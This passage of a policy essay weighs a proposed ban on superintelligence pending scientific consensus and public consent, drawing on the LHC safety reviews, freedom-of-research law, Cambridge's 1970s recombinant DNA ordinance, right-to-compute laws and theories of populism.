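The collider began colliding protons in November 2009, and in 2012 its physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle they had sought for decades. The Earth's survival is only weak evidence that the decision to run the collider was sensible. If the risk had been one in a thousand, the experiment would still have ended well 999 times out of a thousand. Some of the feared black holes would also have taken a very long time to grow, at least 300,000 years in one of Giddings and Mangano's scenarios.

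The argument CERN had before it started the collider is the better reason to think it was right. Physicists reviewed the risk in 1999, 2003 and 2008, and the last review was the strongest, partly because the critics persisted. Further checks would have done little harm. An electrical fault damaged the machine nine days after the first protons went round, and delayed the first collisions by more than a year anyway.

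Defenders of the Statement on Superintelligence can accept the collider as a precedent. Nearly all particle physicists agreed that it was safe and could show why, which is roughly what the Statement's first condition requires. AI researchers don't agree that superintelligence would be safe. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 letter on the risk of extinction from AI, whereas CERN's physicists dismissed the idea that their machine could destroy the Earth.

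The probabilities are also very different. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the objection that anyone could block a project by claiming a sufficiently terrible outcome, however unlikely, and replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Even Dean Ball's estimate of 0.01%, given while arguing against a ban, is a hundred times the one in a million in the example above. These estimates are personal judgements, and nobody can check them against natural evidence like the survival of white dwarfs, because no superintelligence has ever occurred in nature. But without such evidence, nobody can settle the argument about superintelligence the way the argument about the collider was settled.

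The precedent fits the Statement's second condition less well. Johnson mentions a poll in which most people thought the collider was not worth the risk. CERN's John Ellis described the poll to colleagues in 2008. If public approval had been required, the collider might never have started, even though nearly every expert thought it was safe. Some of the people who objected may have misjudged the danger, but others could reasonably have thought that a discovery with no practical use didn't justify any risk to the planet. Superintelligence would at least offer them more in return.

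If scientists agree that a superintelligent system is safe, Ord's formula will apply to their argument too. Suppose the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is 10%. The overall risk is at least one in a thousand, or about eight million expected deaths. It would be worth having Kent's second team, paid to look for flaws in the argument, before asking the public to vote.

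## Whether freedom of research limits what voters may forbid

If voters had blocked the Large Hadron Collider, physicists could have objected that research is a right. On this view, a majority may not forbid an experiment because it dislikes the likely result, just as it may not forbid an unpopular religion. The same objection applies to requiring public consent for superintelligence, and it holds however large the majority is, because rights are meant to protect people from majorities.

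### Polanyi and Mill

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi compared scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Each watches for a piece they can place because of someone else's move. A director who assigned the pieces would limit the group to what one person could do, and Polanyi thought central control would do the same to science.

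Polanyi also thought discoveries were too unpredictable to steer. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell discussed the technical uses of relativity on a BBC panel, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi took this to show that nobody can direct research towards useful ends, but the episode also shows that research with no apparent use can lead to a weapon.

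Polanyi's argument gives AI companies little support. He set aside industrial and government laboratories and wanted academic science to be "exterritorial", or outside the ordinary authority of the state. He also conceded that a society might come to abhor science and stop whole branches of it, as the Soviet Union did with genetics. He thought this would mutilate science, but his jigsaw argument is about steering research, whereas a ban on superintelligence would stop it. *Science in a Democratic Republic* (2022) criticises him for underplaying how much science depends on, and can disrupt, the rest of society.

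John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that an unpopular opinion may be wholly or partly true, and that even a false one keeps people from holding the truth as a mere prejudice. But he did not think actions should be as free as opinions. In his example, a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. By this reasoning, an essay in favour of superintelligence is an opinion, while training a superintelligence is an action that could hurt other people.

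### Kitcher's reply

In his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher doubts that Mill's argument directly covers scientific research. Mill wanted people to be free to decide how to live, so he mainly defended the beliefs they build their lives around. Kitcher adds that some research could take that freedom away from others.

Kitcher's main example is research into whether a disadvantaged group is naturally less suited to certain jobs. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the evidence will be inconclusive, and that prejudice leads most people to treat inconclusive evidence as proof that the group is less suited. The group then has at least an 80% chance of ending up worse off. If the evidence favours equality, the group gains little, because most people already say they believe in it. Kitcher concludes that scientists should not do the research, because its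 expected harm to the group is large and its expected benefit is almost zero.

He also rejects a blanket exemption for "pure" science. Even the most abstract physics uses money and talent that could have gone elsewhere, so somebody has to judge it worth doing. Researchers may ignore the practical consequences of their work only when these are remote. Companies whose leaders, like Dario Amodei, predict that AI will eliminate millions of jobs can't use that excuse.

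Kitcher doesn't want to hand the decision to voters, though. Carnegie Council notes that he is reluctant to support a legal ban, because people would suspect the authorities of hiding an unwelcome truth. Richardson, in *Philip Kitcher, Science in a Democratic Society, Prometheus Books, 2011*, writes that Kitcher rejects both a science that answers only to itself and "vulgar democracy", meaning unlimited majority rule by untutored citizens. Kitcher prefers small citizen juries that learn about the research from scientists and report back to the public. Richardson objects that such bodies need the power to decide important questions.

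*Two Millian Arguments* suggests that freer criticism among researchers could address Kitcher's worry without any restrictions. That might work when the harm comes from a false belief, which critics can correct, but it would not help against a superintelligence that had escaped control.

### What the law protects

Of the four legal texts below, three protect research explicitly, and all four allow some limits.

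| Text | What it protects | Limits it allows |
|---|---|---|
| German Basic Law, Article 5(3) | Freedom of science, research and teaching | None stated for research, but other constitutional values can justify limits |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 13 | Scientific research "free of constraint", and academic freedom | Proportionate limits, set by law, that serve a general interest or protect other people's rights |
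| UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, Article 15 | The freedom indispensable for research, and everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress | Limits set by law that are compatible with these rights and solely promote the general welfare |
| US First Amendment | Speech and the press, with no mention of research | Strict for rules aimed at ideas, looser for rules aimed at conduct |

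Germany's protection of research is the strongest of the four. Its parliament can restrict research only to protect something else of constitutional rank, such as human life or the environment. That still leaves parliament considerable room for caution. In 2010 the Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, saying that the legislature had a special duty of care because scientists had not settled the long-term effects.

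The EU Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The EU's AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so a university gets more freedom than a company selling a product.

Both sides can cite the UN covenant. Researchers can appeal to their freedom and patients to their right to benefit from new medicines, while a government can reply that preventing a catastrophe promotes the general welfare. The United States signed the covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it, so American developers cannot rely on it to overturn a ban.

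### Code as speech

American law protects publishing much more than experimenting. In 1979 a judge took the very unusual step of temporarily barring a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Laboratory work had less protection in a case that the historian Robin Scheffler (2025) describes in *Asilomar Goes Underground*. In the mid-1980s the consulting firm Arthur D. Little was studying toxic chemicals for the Defense Department, and it challenged a ban on handling them in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The state's highest court upheld the ban and left local health authorities to weigh the risks of the research.

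Computer code is harder to classify, because it can both explain an idea to a reader and make a machine do something. Courts addressed this question in three cases.

- **Bernstein.** Daniel Bernstein wanted to post an encryption program, but export rules required a licence. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999. As Lawfare explains, the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled first and let him post the code. The opinion has no legal force, though other courts often cite it.
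- **Junger.** In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that interests such as national security could still justify restrictions.
- **Corley.** In 2001 a third court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The law, it reasoned, was aimed at what the program did and not at what it said.

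Under Corley, when a rule targets what code does, the government has to show that the rule serves a substantial interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary. This is considerably easier than justifying a rule that targets ideas.

Training an AI model produces weights, the numbers that Lawfare describes as the basis for the model's predictions. A paper on how to train a model is clearly speech, but hardly anybody reads billions of weights to learn what the developer thinks. A limit on training therefore looks more like the order in Corley than the licence in Bernstein.

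The best argument for the developers is that protecting speech sometimes means protecting the tools that produce it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. If a chatbot's answers are speech, a ban on training chatbots might resemble a ban on printing presses. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* argues that many of these answers are protected. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to assume that they were, in a suit over a teenager's suicide that the parties later settled. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* says First Amendment law has not yet settled how to treat outputs to which no human made a meaningful expressive contribution.

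Even if a model's outputs are speech, a ban on superintelligence would leave people free to express any opinion with weaker models. Minnesota's tax fell on newspapers in particular, whereas a limit on computing power would apply regardless of what a model was trained to produce.

Recent litigation has mostly concerned disclosure. Elon Musk's xAI sued over a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, treat California as an early test case. A judge refused to block the law in March 2026, but LawAI reports that he saw "a distinct possibility" of xAI eventually winning, and the company has appealed. Because the appeal is about compelled speech, it may have little bearing on laws that forbid companies to build AI systems. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the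 Weights*, address the more relevant question of whether model weights are protected expression. A court could have to decide that question if someone challenges export controls like those the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026.

### Cambridge stops DNA research

In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. It was to be a P3 laboratory, the second most secure of four levels set by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, and the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. He asked whether such work belonged in one of the country's most densely populated cities.

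On 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the journal of an activist group that had helped raise the alarm. It reports that the moratorium covered only P3 and P4 experiments, while Scheffler says it covered all recombinant DNA work. The council later extended it by three months (The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*).

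The council also asked for a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained in a letter to the council why he had chosen ordinary residents (City of Cambridge, 1976). He thought a board of supporters and opponents would have spent its time trying to win over its neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists, because the dispute was among scientists and most experts already had a view. The members he picked included a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a nurse and an infectious disease doctor. According to Cambridge Day (2026), none of the members had done biological research, and they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides like a jury.

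The board unanimously recommended that the research resume under stricter rules than the NIH's. It said such decisions should not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". It also reported that, because its members came from outside science, the risk of the universities losing money or researchers never became an issue in its discussions. That may have made it easier for the board to be strict.

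The council passed the rules 9–0 on 7 February 1977. Even Vellucci, who had wanted a ban, voted for them (The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*). The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to:

- train their staff and write a safety manual;
- use specially weakened organisms in P3 experiments;
- test the organisms for resistance to common antibiotics;
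- monitor whether organisms were surviving in workers' intestines;
- report unusual illnesses.

It also prohibited experiments more hazardous than these and set fines of $200 a day. A city committee would oversee the work.

The Economist's *One city's concern* reported a total delay of seven months, and some scientists were still unhappy afterwards. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city prohibited experiments that he wanted to do and that the NIH allowed. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert took some of his gene cloning to a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared delays at home.

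### Biotechnology after the ordinance

Gilbert also helped found Biogen, which in 1980 became the first commercial biotechnology company to choose Cambridge. One investor had warned against the city's rules, but Biogen's finance chief wrote that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", while nearby towns were still uncertain. When the company approached the city, it turned out that Cambridge had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978. Biogen helped revive it and accepted inspections and fees, as long as it did not need new approval every year.

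A rival, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to a meeting. The city refused a permit and seemed ready to consider a complete ban, and the company left. It then opened a laboratory in Boston after a fight with another neighbourhood, and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA. The industry had begun to ask for them, partly because banks were reluctant to finance a laboratory that angry neighbours might later close (MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, 2025). Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, likewise argue that Cambridge's ordinance, then the most restrictive in the country, anchored the industry there. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge, and Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from the research anywhere.

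In GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), David Clem, who was a city councillor at the time and later developed laboratory buildings, said companies came to Cambridge "because the rules were established". This probably overstates the rules' importance. Biogen's American advisers mainly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. Genentech chose South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation, and biotechnology flourished there too. In a 1990 survey, two thirds of companies still worried that local regulations would be an obstacle.

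Cambridge shows that a city can halt research, let lay people examine it and still keep the industry. But the moratorium had an end date, and the board was free to come out in favor of the research. A permanent ban, which Vellucci wanted, might well have driven the companies away, as Somerville's resistance drove away the Genetics Institute.

The residents also had an easier task than the public would have with superintelligence. They could require weakened bacteria and sterilised waste, and the NIH had already drafted most of the rules. Nobody has comparable rules for controlling a system that can outthink its operators.

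### The right to compute

Some American legislators want to protect computing itself. Montana's governor signed the first "right to compute" law on 16 April 2025 (MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*). Under the law, government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest" (Montana Legislature's *Right to compute*, 2025). American courts call this test strict scrutiny, and it is the hardest for a government to pass.

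The Montana Legislature's *Legislative findings* (2025) derives the right from the property and free expression clauses of the state constitution. Its *Definitions* (2025) describes a compelling interest as one "of the highest order" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. BillTrack50 lists public safety, fraud prevention and the protection of minors from harmful synthetic content as examples. The legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) also requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure. An earlier draft would have required operators to be able to disable the AI.

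Supporters see such laws as protection against indirect bans. NetChoice, an industry group, argues that the cost of complying with AI rules can amount to a ban even if legislators did not intend one. But other states have been slow to follow Montana.

- New Hampshire's House rejected a constitutional amendment in January 2026 (LegiList's *CACR 6*).
- An ordinary bill there also failed to become law (Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026)). ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* had said that it would make the state second after Montana.
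- Ohio considered a similar bill in 2025, with support from the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank.

Montana's law would be a weak defence against a ban on superintelligence. It protects computing for *lawful* purposes, and a ban would make developing superintelligence unlawful, although a court might reject such an easy way around the right. The Montana legislature could also repeal the law or add an exception, and a valid federal ban would override it. The law is more likely to constrain a city or state agency that restricts computing without the legislature's support.

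### Which bans would survive

A rule against publishing papers on superintelligence would be very hard to defend in Germany or the United States. A limit on the largest training runs would be much easier, because it restricts an industrial activity and can leave most research unrestricted. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If a ban started at that threshold and each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a university with 1,000 chips would need about eight years to reach it, while a company with 100,000 would need about a month.

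Such a ban might not stay narrow. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds every year, the limit would have to fall by a factor of 243 in five years to keep stopping the same systems. The university could then reach the limit in 12 days. Courts might accept the wider ban if the danger were well established, but it would affect far more researchers.

The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its prohibition only once scientists agree that superintelligence is safe and there is "strong public buy-in". The first condition would be easier to defend in court. While scientists disagree about safety, a government can defend the ban as protection against serious harm, much as Germany defended its rules on modified crops. Once scientists agree, that defence is mostly gone, and only the lack of public buy-in keeps the ban in force.

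The government would then need another reason. Preventing mass unemployment or a dangerous concentration of power might count as a general interest under the EU Charter. A German government would have to connect these harms to something the constitution protects, and could not rely on majority opposition alone. In the United States, if courts treat training as conduct, a legislature usually needs only a rational reason to restrict it, and protecting jobs would probably be enough. Freedom of research may therefore limit what voters can forbid much more in Germany than in the United States, where companies are building the most advanced systems.

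## Whether the demand for public consent is populist

Supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence often contrast ordinary people, whom nobody asked, with a few companies going ahead anyway. Critics could call this populism, which is usually an insult. Muro (2017), in *Populism in Europe*, compares the word to "terrorism", another label people mostly apply to opponents they would rather ignore. Müller (2016), in *What Is Populism?*, notes that Americans tend to associate populism with egalitarian politics, and Europeans with irresponsible promises. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser think the concept can be more than a "battle term" if it is clearly defined. Scholars have proposed several definitions, and the demand for consent fits some of them much better than others.

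### Four theories of populism

The political scientist Cas Mudde published a widely used definition of populism in 2004 and restated it in a 2019 lecture, *Populism in Europe*. He calls populism a "thin-centred" ideology that divides society into a pure people and a corrupt elite, and holds that politics should express the people's general will. It is thin because it covers few questions, so populists usually combine it with another ideology, such as socialism or nationalism. Because the division is moral, populists regard their opponents as wicked, whereas pluralists expect people with different interests to disagree and compromise.

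Müller defines populism more narrowly. He argues that criticising elites isn't enough to make somebody a populist, because nearly every American presidential candidate runs "against Washington". Populists also claim that they alone represent the people. After the Brexit referendum, for example, Nigel Farage called the result a victory for "real people", which left out the 48% who had voted to remain. Other politicians claim to represent people too, but they accept that an election can prove them wrong. When populists lose, they say that the system was rigged or that the true majority stayed silent.

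The philosopher Ernesto Laclau saw populism as a way of building alliances. Suppose one group wants housing, another wants clean water and a third wants jobs, and the government ignores them all. They may come to see themselves as one people with a common enemy, and unite behind a name or slogan. The more demands the slogan covers, the vaguer it becomes. Laclau thought radical politics should build a people in this way. Stanley credits him with drawing attention to the conflict between people and elite, instead of trying to define populism by particular policies.

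William Riker used the word for a theory of voting. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that elections cannot reveal a popular will for governments to carry out, because the same preferences can produce different winners under different procedures. Suppose voters rank three policies on superintelligence like this:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
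| 35% | Ban | Licensing | No limits |
| 33% | Licensing | No limits | Ban |
| 32% | No limits | Ban | Licensing |

The last group might fear a government monopoly even more than a ban. In head-to-head votes, the ban then beats licensing by 67% to 33%, licensing beats no limits by 68% to 32%, and no limits beats the ban by 65% to 35%. Every policy loses to one of the others, so if officials hold two votes in a row, with the winner of the first facing the remaining policy, the policy they leave out of the first vote will win the second.

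Later scholars have questioned how often such cycles happen. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll compared three rather similar policies and found no cycle, because safety standards beat both a ban and no regulation. A yes-or-no vote can't produce a cycle, though somebody still has to choose the question.

Riker still valued elections because voters can use them to remove officials they dislike. A supporter of public consent can make the same modest case for a vote on superintelligence. Voters could stop the project even if they opposed it for different reasons, and no one would have to claim that the result expressed a single will.

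### Populism about science

Some populists direct their anger at scientists instead of politicians. Mede, Schäfer and colleagues (2022), in *Who supports science-related populism?*, define this attitude by four beliefs:

- ordinary people are good and share a reliable common sense;
- scientists and other experts are a self-interested elite;
- the people should have a say in what scientists research;
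- common sense should count for more than scientific studies.

A person must hold all four beliefs to count as a science-related populist. Researchers measure the attitude with the SciPop Scale, which has two statements for each belief. *The Effect of Science-Related Populism on Vaccination Attitudes and Decisions* lists the statements, including "scientists are in cahoots with politics and business". In the Swiss survey by Mede and colleagues, respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged each pair of answers and took the lowest of the four averages as the person's score.

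Suppose a supporter of the Statement averages 4 on believing ordinary people are good, 2 on believing scientists are selfish, 5 on wanting a say in research and 1.5 on preferring common sense to studies. The score is a low 1.5, although the mean of the four numbers is about 3.1. This person wants a say in research but trusts its findings.

In the 2019 Swiss survey of 1,050 people, only 2.8% scored 4 or more, and 55.1% scored 2 or less. The average was 2.22, but averaging all eight answers would have given 3.02. People with high scores tended to know less about science but be more interested in it. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* found that the attitude goes with lower trust in scientific methods and with right-leaning politics.

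The Statement matches the third belief, because it would let the public stop a line of research even after scientists had agreed it was safe. It conflicts with the fourth, because scientists would judge the safety of superintelligence, no matter how confident everyone else felt.

### The campaign's own words

The table below compares what supporters have written and said with these definitions. It covers the Statement, the institute's press release, Max Tegmark's closing remarks in his debate with Dean Ball, and two texts from 2026. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) attacks Anthropic's chief executive. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, an unsigned post on the Effective Altruism Forum, promotes a campaign called Sapiens First.

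| Text | Pure people against corrupt elite (Mudde) | Claims to speak for the whole people (Müller) | Unites unrelated grievances (Laclau) | Common sense above science (Mede and Schäfer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Statement | No | No | Yes, through its signatories | No |
| Press release | Partly | Nearly | Yes | No |
| Tegmark's closing remarks | Partly | Nearly | Yes | No |
| Lovely's essay | Mostly | Partly | Only a little | No |
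| Sapiens First post | Partly | No | Yes | No |

The Statement mentions no elite, and its first condition is hard to reconcile with populism in Mudde's sense. If 90% of the public wanted superintelligence and scientists did not agree that it was safe, the ban would stay. A populist who thinks politics should follow the general will has no reason to give scientists that power. Some populists do give experts a role. Social Credit, a Canadian movement, wanted the people to set the broad direction of policy and experts to decide how to implement it. But those experts were supposed to serve the people's wishes, whereas under the Statement scientists could block them.

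The press release comes closer to populism. Hardin quotes the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, as saying, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Aguirre then spoke for humanity based on one American poll. But a populist in Müller's sense would do so without any poll, and would continue even if a later poll showed that people disagreed. Aguirre also said that the companies were out of step with scientists and religious leaders as well as the public. Both groups are elites and may disagree with the public.

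The early signatories included Prince Harry, a papal adviser and five Nobel laureates. Their presence makes the demand look less like a revolt against the elite, but it could still be populist, because populists can accept elite leaders. Müller points out that Donald Trump's supporters know he is rich and trust him to act for them anyway.

In the debate that Shapira hosted, Tegmark described the people who want superintelligence as "a small fringe group from Silicon Valley". He said that when a journalist asked what Steve Bannon had in common with Susan Rice and the faith leaders, he replied that they were all human. The institute has since built a campaign called Protect What's Human on this idea. If one side is "pro-human", its opponents are presumably against humanity, which is close to the exclusion Müller warns about. But Tegmark didn't treat Ball that way. He praised Ball's work in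 government and wanted policymakers like him to draft the law. His proposed regulator, staffed by independent experts, is nearer to technocracy than to populism.

Laclau's theory fits the coalition best. According to Tegmark, Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders both disliked the idea of workers living on handouts, Bannon because conservatives like him see such payments as socialism, and Sanders because he fears the power they would give a few people in San Francisco. "Superintelligence" is a single name for these fears and several others, and Tegmark kept the Statement vague on purpose. Mixed motives alone don't make a coalition populist. Oil companies, solar developers and unions all supported the permitting law that Trump signed in December 2026, but few people would call that alliance populist, since it didn't set a people against an elite.

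Lovely writes of the superintelligence race, "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." It is true that no one voted for it, but how people would vote is a prediction. Müller says populist leaders want a referendum to confirm what they have already decided the people think, and Lovely sounds sure of the answer. But Lovely also suggests a citizens' assembly or a referendum on whether to let AI systems improve themselves, and either could contradict that prediction.

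Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of acting "without the consent of the people". The words "tyrannical" and "the people" set a public against its rulers, but they are also ordinary democratic language. The American Declaration of Independence bases government on "the consent of the governed". Someone who complains that nobody asked the people need not claim to know what they would have said.

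The same is true of politicians. Journalists often call Sanders a populist, but Müller disagrees, because Sanders attacks the rich without claiming that he alone speaks for the people. Sanders has also relied on experts on AI. Common Dreams reports that in April 2026 he brought American and Chinese specialists to the Capitol to discuss the danger of losing control of advanced systems.

### What the American founders distrusted

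In his closing remarks, Tegmark said that America was founded to be run by the people. Ball agreed but said that the founders, who were "deeply distrustful of raw democratic impulse", had deliberately made it hard to pass laws. He argued that laws give new powers to a state that has a monopoly on legitimate violence, so popular demand isn't enough to justify a new law.

James Madison made the classic version of this argument in the *Federalist Papers*. In No. 10 he hoped that elected representatives would "refine and enlarge the public views". No. 63, which historians usually attribute to him, defends the Senate as protecting the people from their own "temporary errors and delusions", but also argues that the "cool and deliberate sense of the community" should prevail over its rulers in the end. On this view, the Senate delays decisions to give the public time to reach that considered judgement.

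The charge of populism is a good objection to a snap referendum, but the Statement doesn't call for one. A prohibition would have to get through the House, the Senate and the President, like any other law. The public could later give its approval through Congress too, or after months of discussion in a citizens' assembly.

None of these filters applies to a company's decision to build superintelligence, which a few executives can make without a vote, a second chamber or a public hearing. If the founders distrusted a majority acting on impulse, they would hardly have preferred a few people doing the same. A column in Daily Maverick, a South African news site, describes the demand for a public say as "anti-monarchy" rather than anti-technology.

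Ball could answer that companies can't pass laws or imprison anyone, and that private projects don't normally need the public's permission. That is true of most products, but the argument is weaker for a technology that could give its owner powers only states have now. Ball himself fears a future in which a small group controls a decisive tool of violence.

Even some people whom supporters of public consent criticise accept part of the case for it. In November 2026 Axios reported that other AI executives were objecting to a view common inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said his essays had constantly stressed "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes".

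Lovely replied that any such process would start with deciding whether to build the technology at all. Amodei's other proposals mostly concern what happens after that decision. In September he wrote that society must have a say in how AI is *used*. In February he had suggested that representative governments might one day help write the constitution for Claude, the document meant to guide the behaviour of Anthropic's AI, but that legislatures were too slow to do so yet. Anthropic had earlier asked roughly 1,000 Americans for their views on the constitution, though the company decided how to use their answers.

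Lovely concludes that Amodei treats democratic control as desirable, but for later. Amodei's own timelines support this, since he says joint governance would take years to set up and thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2027. Lovely goes too far in suggesting that Amodei would never accept a subordinate role. When CBS asked in September whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said he would, "to the right combination of governments", but then retreated to "some kind of oversight".

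### Whether campaigners should use populist anger

The institute's press release contains two styles of campaigning. Yoshua Bengio talks about finding out scientifically how to design AI systems that cannot harm people. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt accuses big technology companies of wanting to "turn us all into slop junkies and make zillions of dollars".

The Sapiens First post favours the angrier style. Its author thinks that superintelligence is very near, that neither American party is ready for it and that political change comes from movements. The author argues that a populist movement is coming anyway, so people who want AI reform should join the activists and steer it. The author also wants them to accept uncomfortable allies, as the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny did when he worked with white supremacists against Vladimir Putin. The example is discouraging because the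 alliance did not bring Putin down and Navalny died in prison in 2024. The post attracted no comments, so it may not represent many people.

Müller considers a similar strategy on the European left and calls it "redundant or dangerous". Campaigners who only want to build a majority for a policy can do so without inventing a unified people. If they really adopt the populist claim to speak for everyone, they also adopt its intolerance.

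Supporters of the Statement have a further reason for caution, because they need the public to believe scientists. A campaign could stir up anger by saying that AI researchers are all in the pay of the companies. But if researchers later agreed that superintelligence was safe, people who had believed the campaign would reject the finding, however good the evidence. In the 2025 poll, 30% of Americans would never accept superhuman AI, so a simple majority for building it would need more than 71% of everyone else. If a campaign raised that 30% to 40%, the majority would need more than 83% of the rest. That might please someone who wants a permanent ban, but it should not please someone who sincerely wants a ban only until its conditions are met.

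Anger can also fade once its immediate cause is gone. A movement built on anger over electricity bills, for example, could lose much of its support if data centre developers offered to pay them, even though companies would still be developing AI in the same way.

### Whether talk of superintelligence serves the elite

Some critics of the AI companies also object to warnings about superintelligence. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that executives who predict catastrophe present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians. By his account, they imply that because the technology is inevitable and deadly, the public should give them money, leave them largely unregulated and hope they build it before someone worse does. He writes that governments meanwhile neglect harms AI already causes, such as the constant monitoring of warehouse workers.

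O'Sullivan's best evidence comes from OpenAI, whose board tried to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire them. Altman soon returned, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. O'Sullivan takes this as proof that the company's talk of saving humanity mattered little compared with its investors' interests. He may be right about OpenAI, but a warning can be true even when executives exploit it.

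Others have made similar complaints since. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that the choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Higdon (2026), in *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms*, accuses the industry of using fantasies to hide its financial weakness and deflect demands for regulation. But local resistance to AI grew as talk of superintelligence spread, which suggests that the distraction is not very effective. Local moratoriums on data centres multiplied in 2026, and on 20 October protesters took a national "Freeze AI" walkout to the Memphis city council.

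The charge fits the executives better than it fits the Statement. A prohibition would stop the project their investors are paying for, and asking for one implies that superintelligence is not inevitable. O'Sullivan's own position is close to a demand for public consent. He wants citizens' assemblies with real authority, proof of safety before deployment and international limits on the most dangerous research. He also says that whether to pursue human-level AI is a choice about values, which citizens can debate without understanding the engineering.

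He attacks a "small corporate elite" too, so Mudde's definition partly fits him. But the people he wants to empower include unions, Indigenous groups, disability activists and towns, and he expects them to want different things. He writes of "publics", in the plural. Müller, borrowing a remark from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, thinks "the people" can appear only in the plural, and treats this as a mark of democratic politics.

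### Whether being populist would count against it

The American movement that first called itself Populist, in the 1890s, demanded the secret ballot, a graduated income tax and the direct election of senators. Americans later adopted all three. Direct election removed one of the founders' filters between voters and government, since state legislatures had previously chosen senators. Cold War historians accused the Populists of paranoia and racism, and some of the evidence was ugly. One Populist leader, Tom Watson, complained of "red-eyed Jewish millionaires", but his prejudice was not a reason to reject the secret ballot.

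Similarly, the chance that superintelligence would escape control doesn't depend on who warns about it, so calling the Statement populist doesn't answer the case for its first condition.

It matters more for the second, because a consent requirement works only if people accept the public's consent when it is given. Suppose scientists agree that a superintelligent system is safe, and 60% of voters choose to build it. Opponents might campaign for another vote in four years, as losing sides normally do in a democracy. But if they say that the real people voted no and that the 60% were dupes of Silicon Valley, they have become populists in Müller's sense, and no vote in favor would satisfy them.

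Developers face the same test. If 60% voted no, an executive might continue the work in another country, arguing that the public had failed to understand the technology. Müller sees technocrats as the mirror image of populists. Technocrats believe there is only one correct policy, and populists believe there is only one authentic popular will, so neither sees much need for debate or much reason to accept a vote that goes against them.
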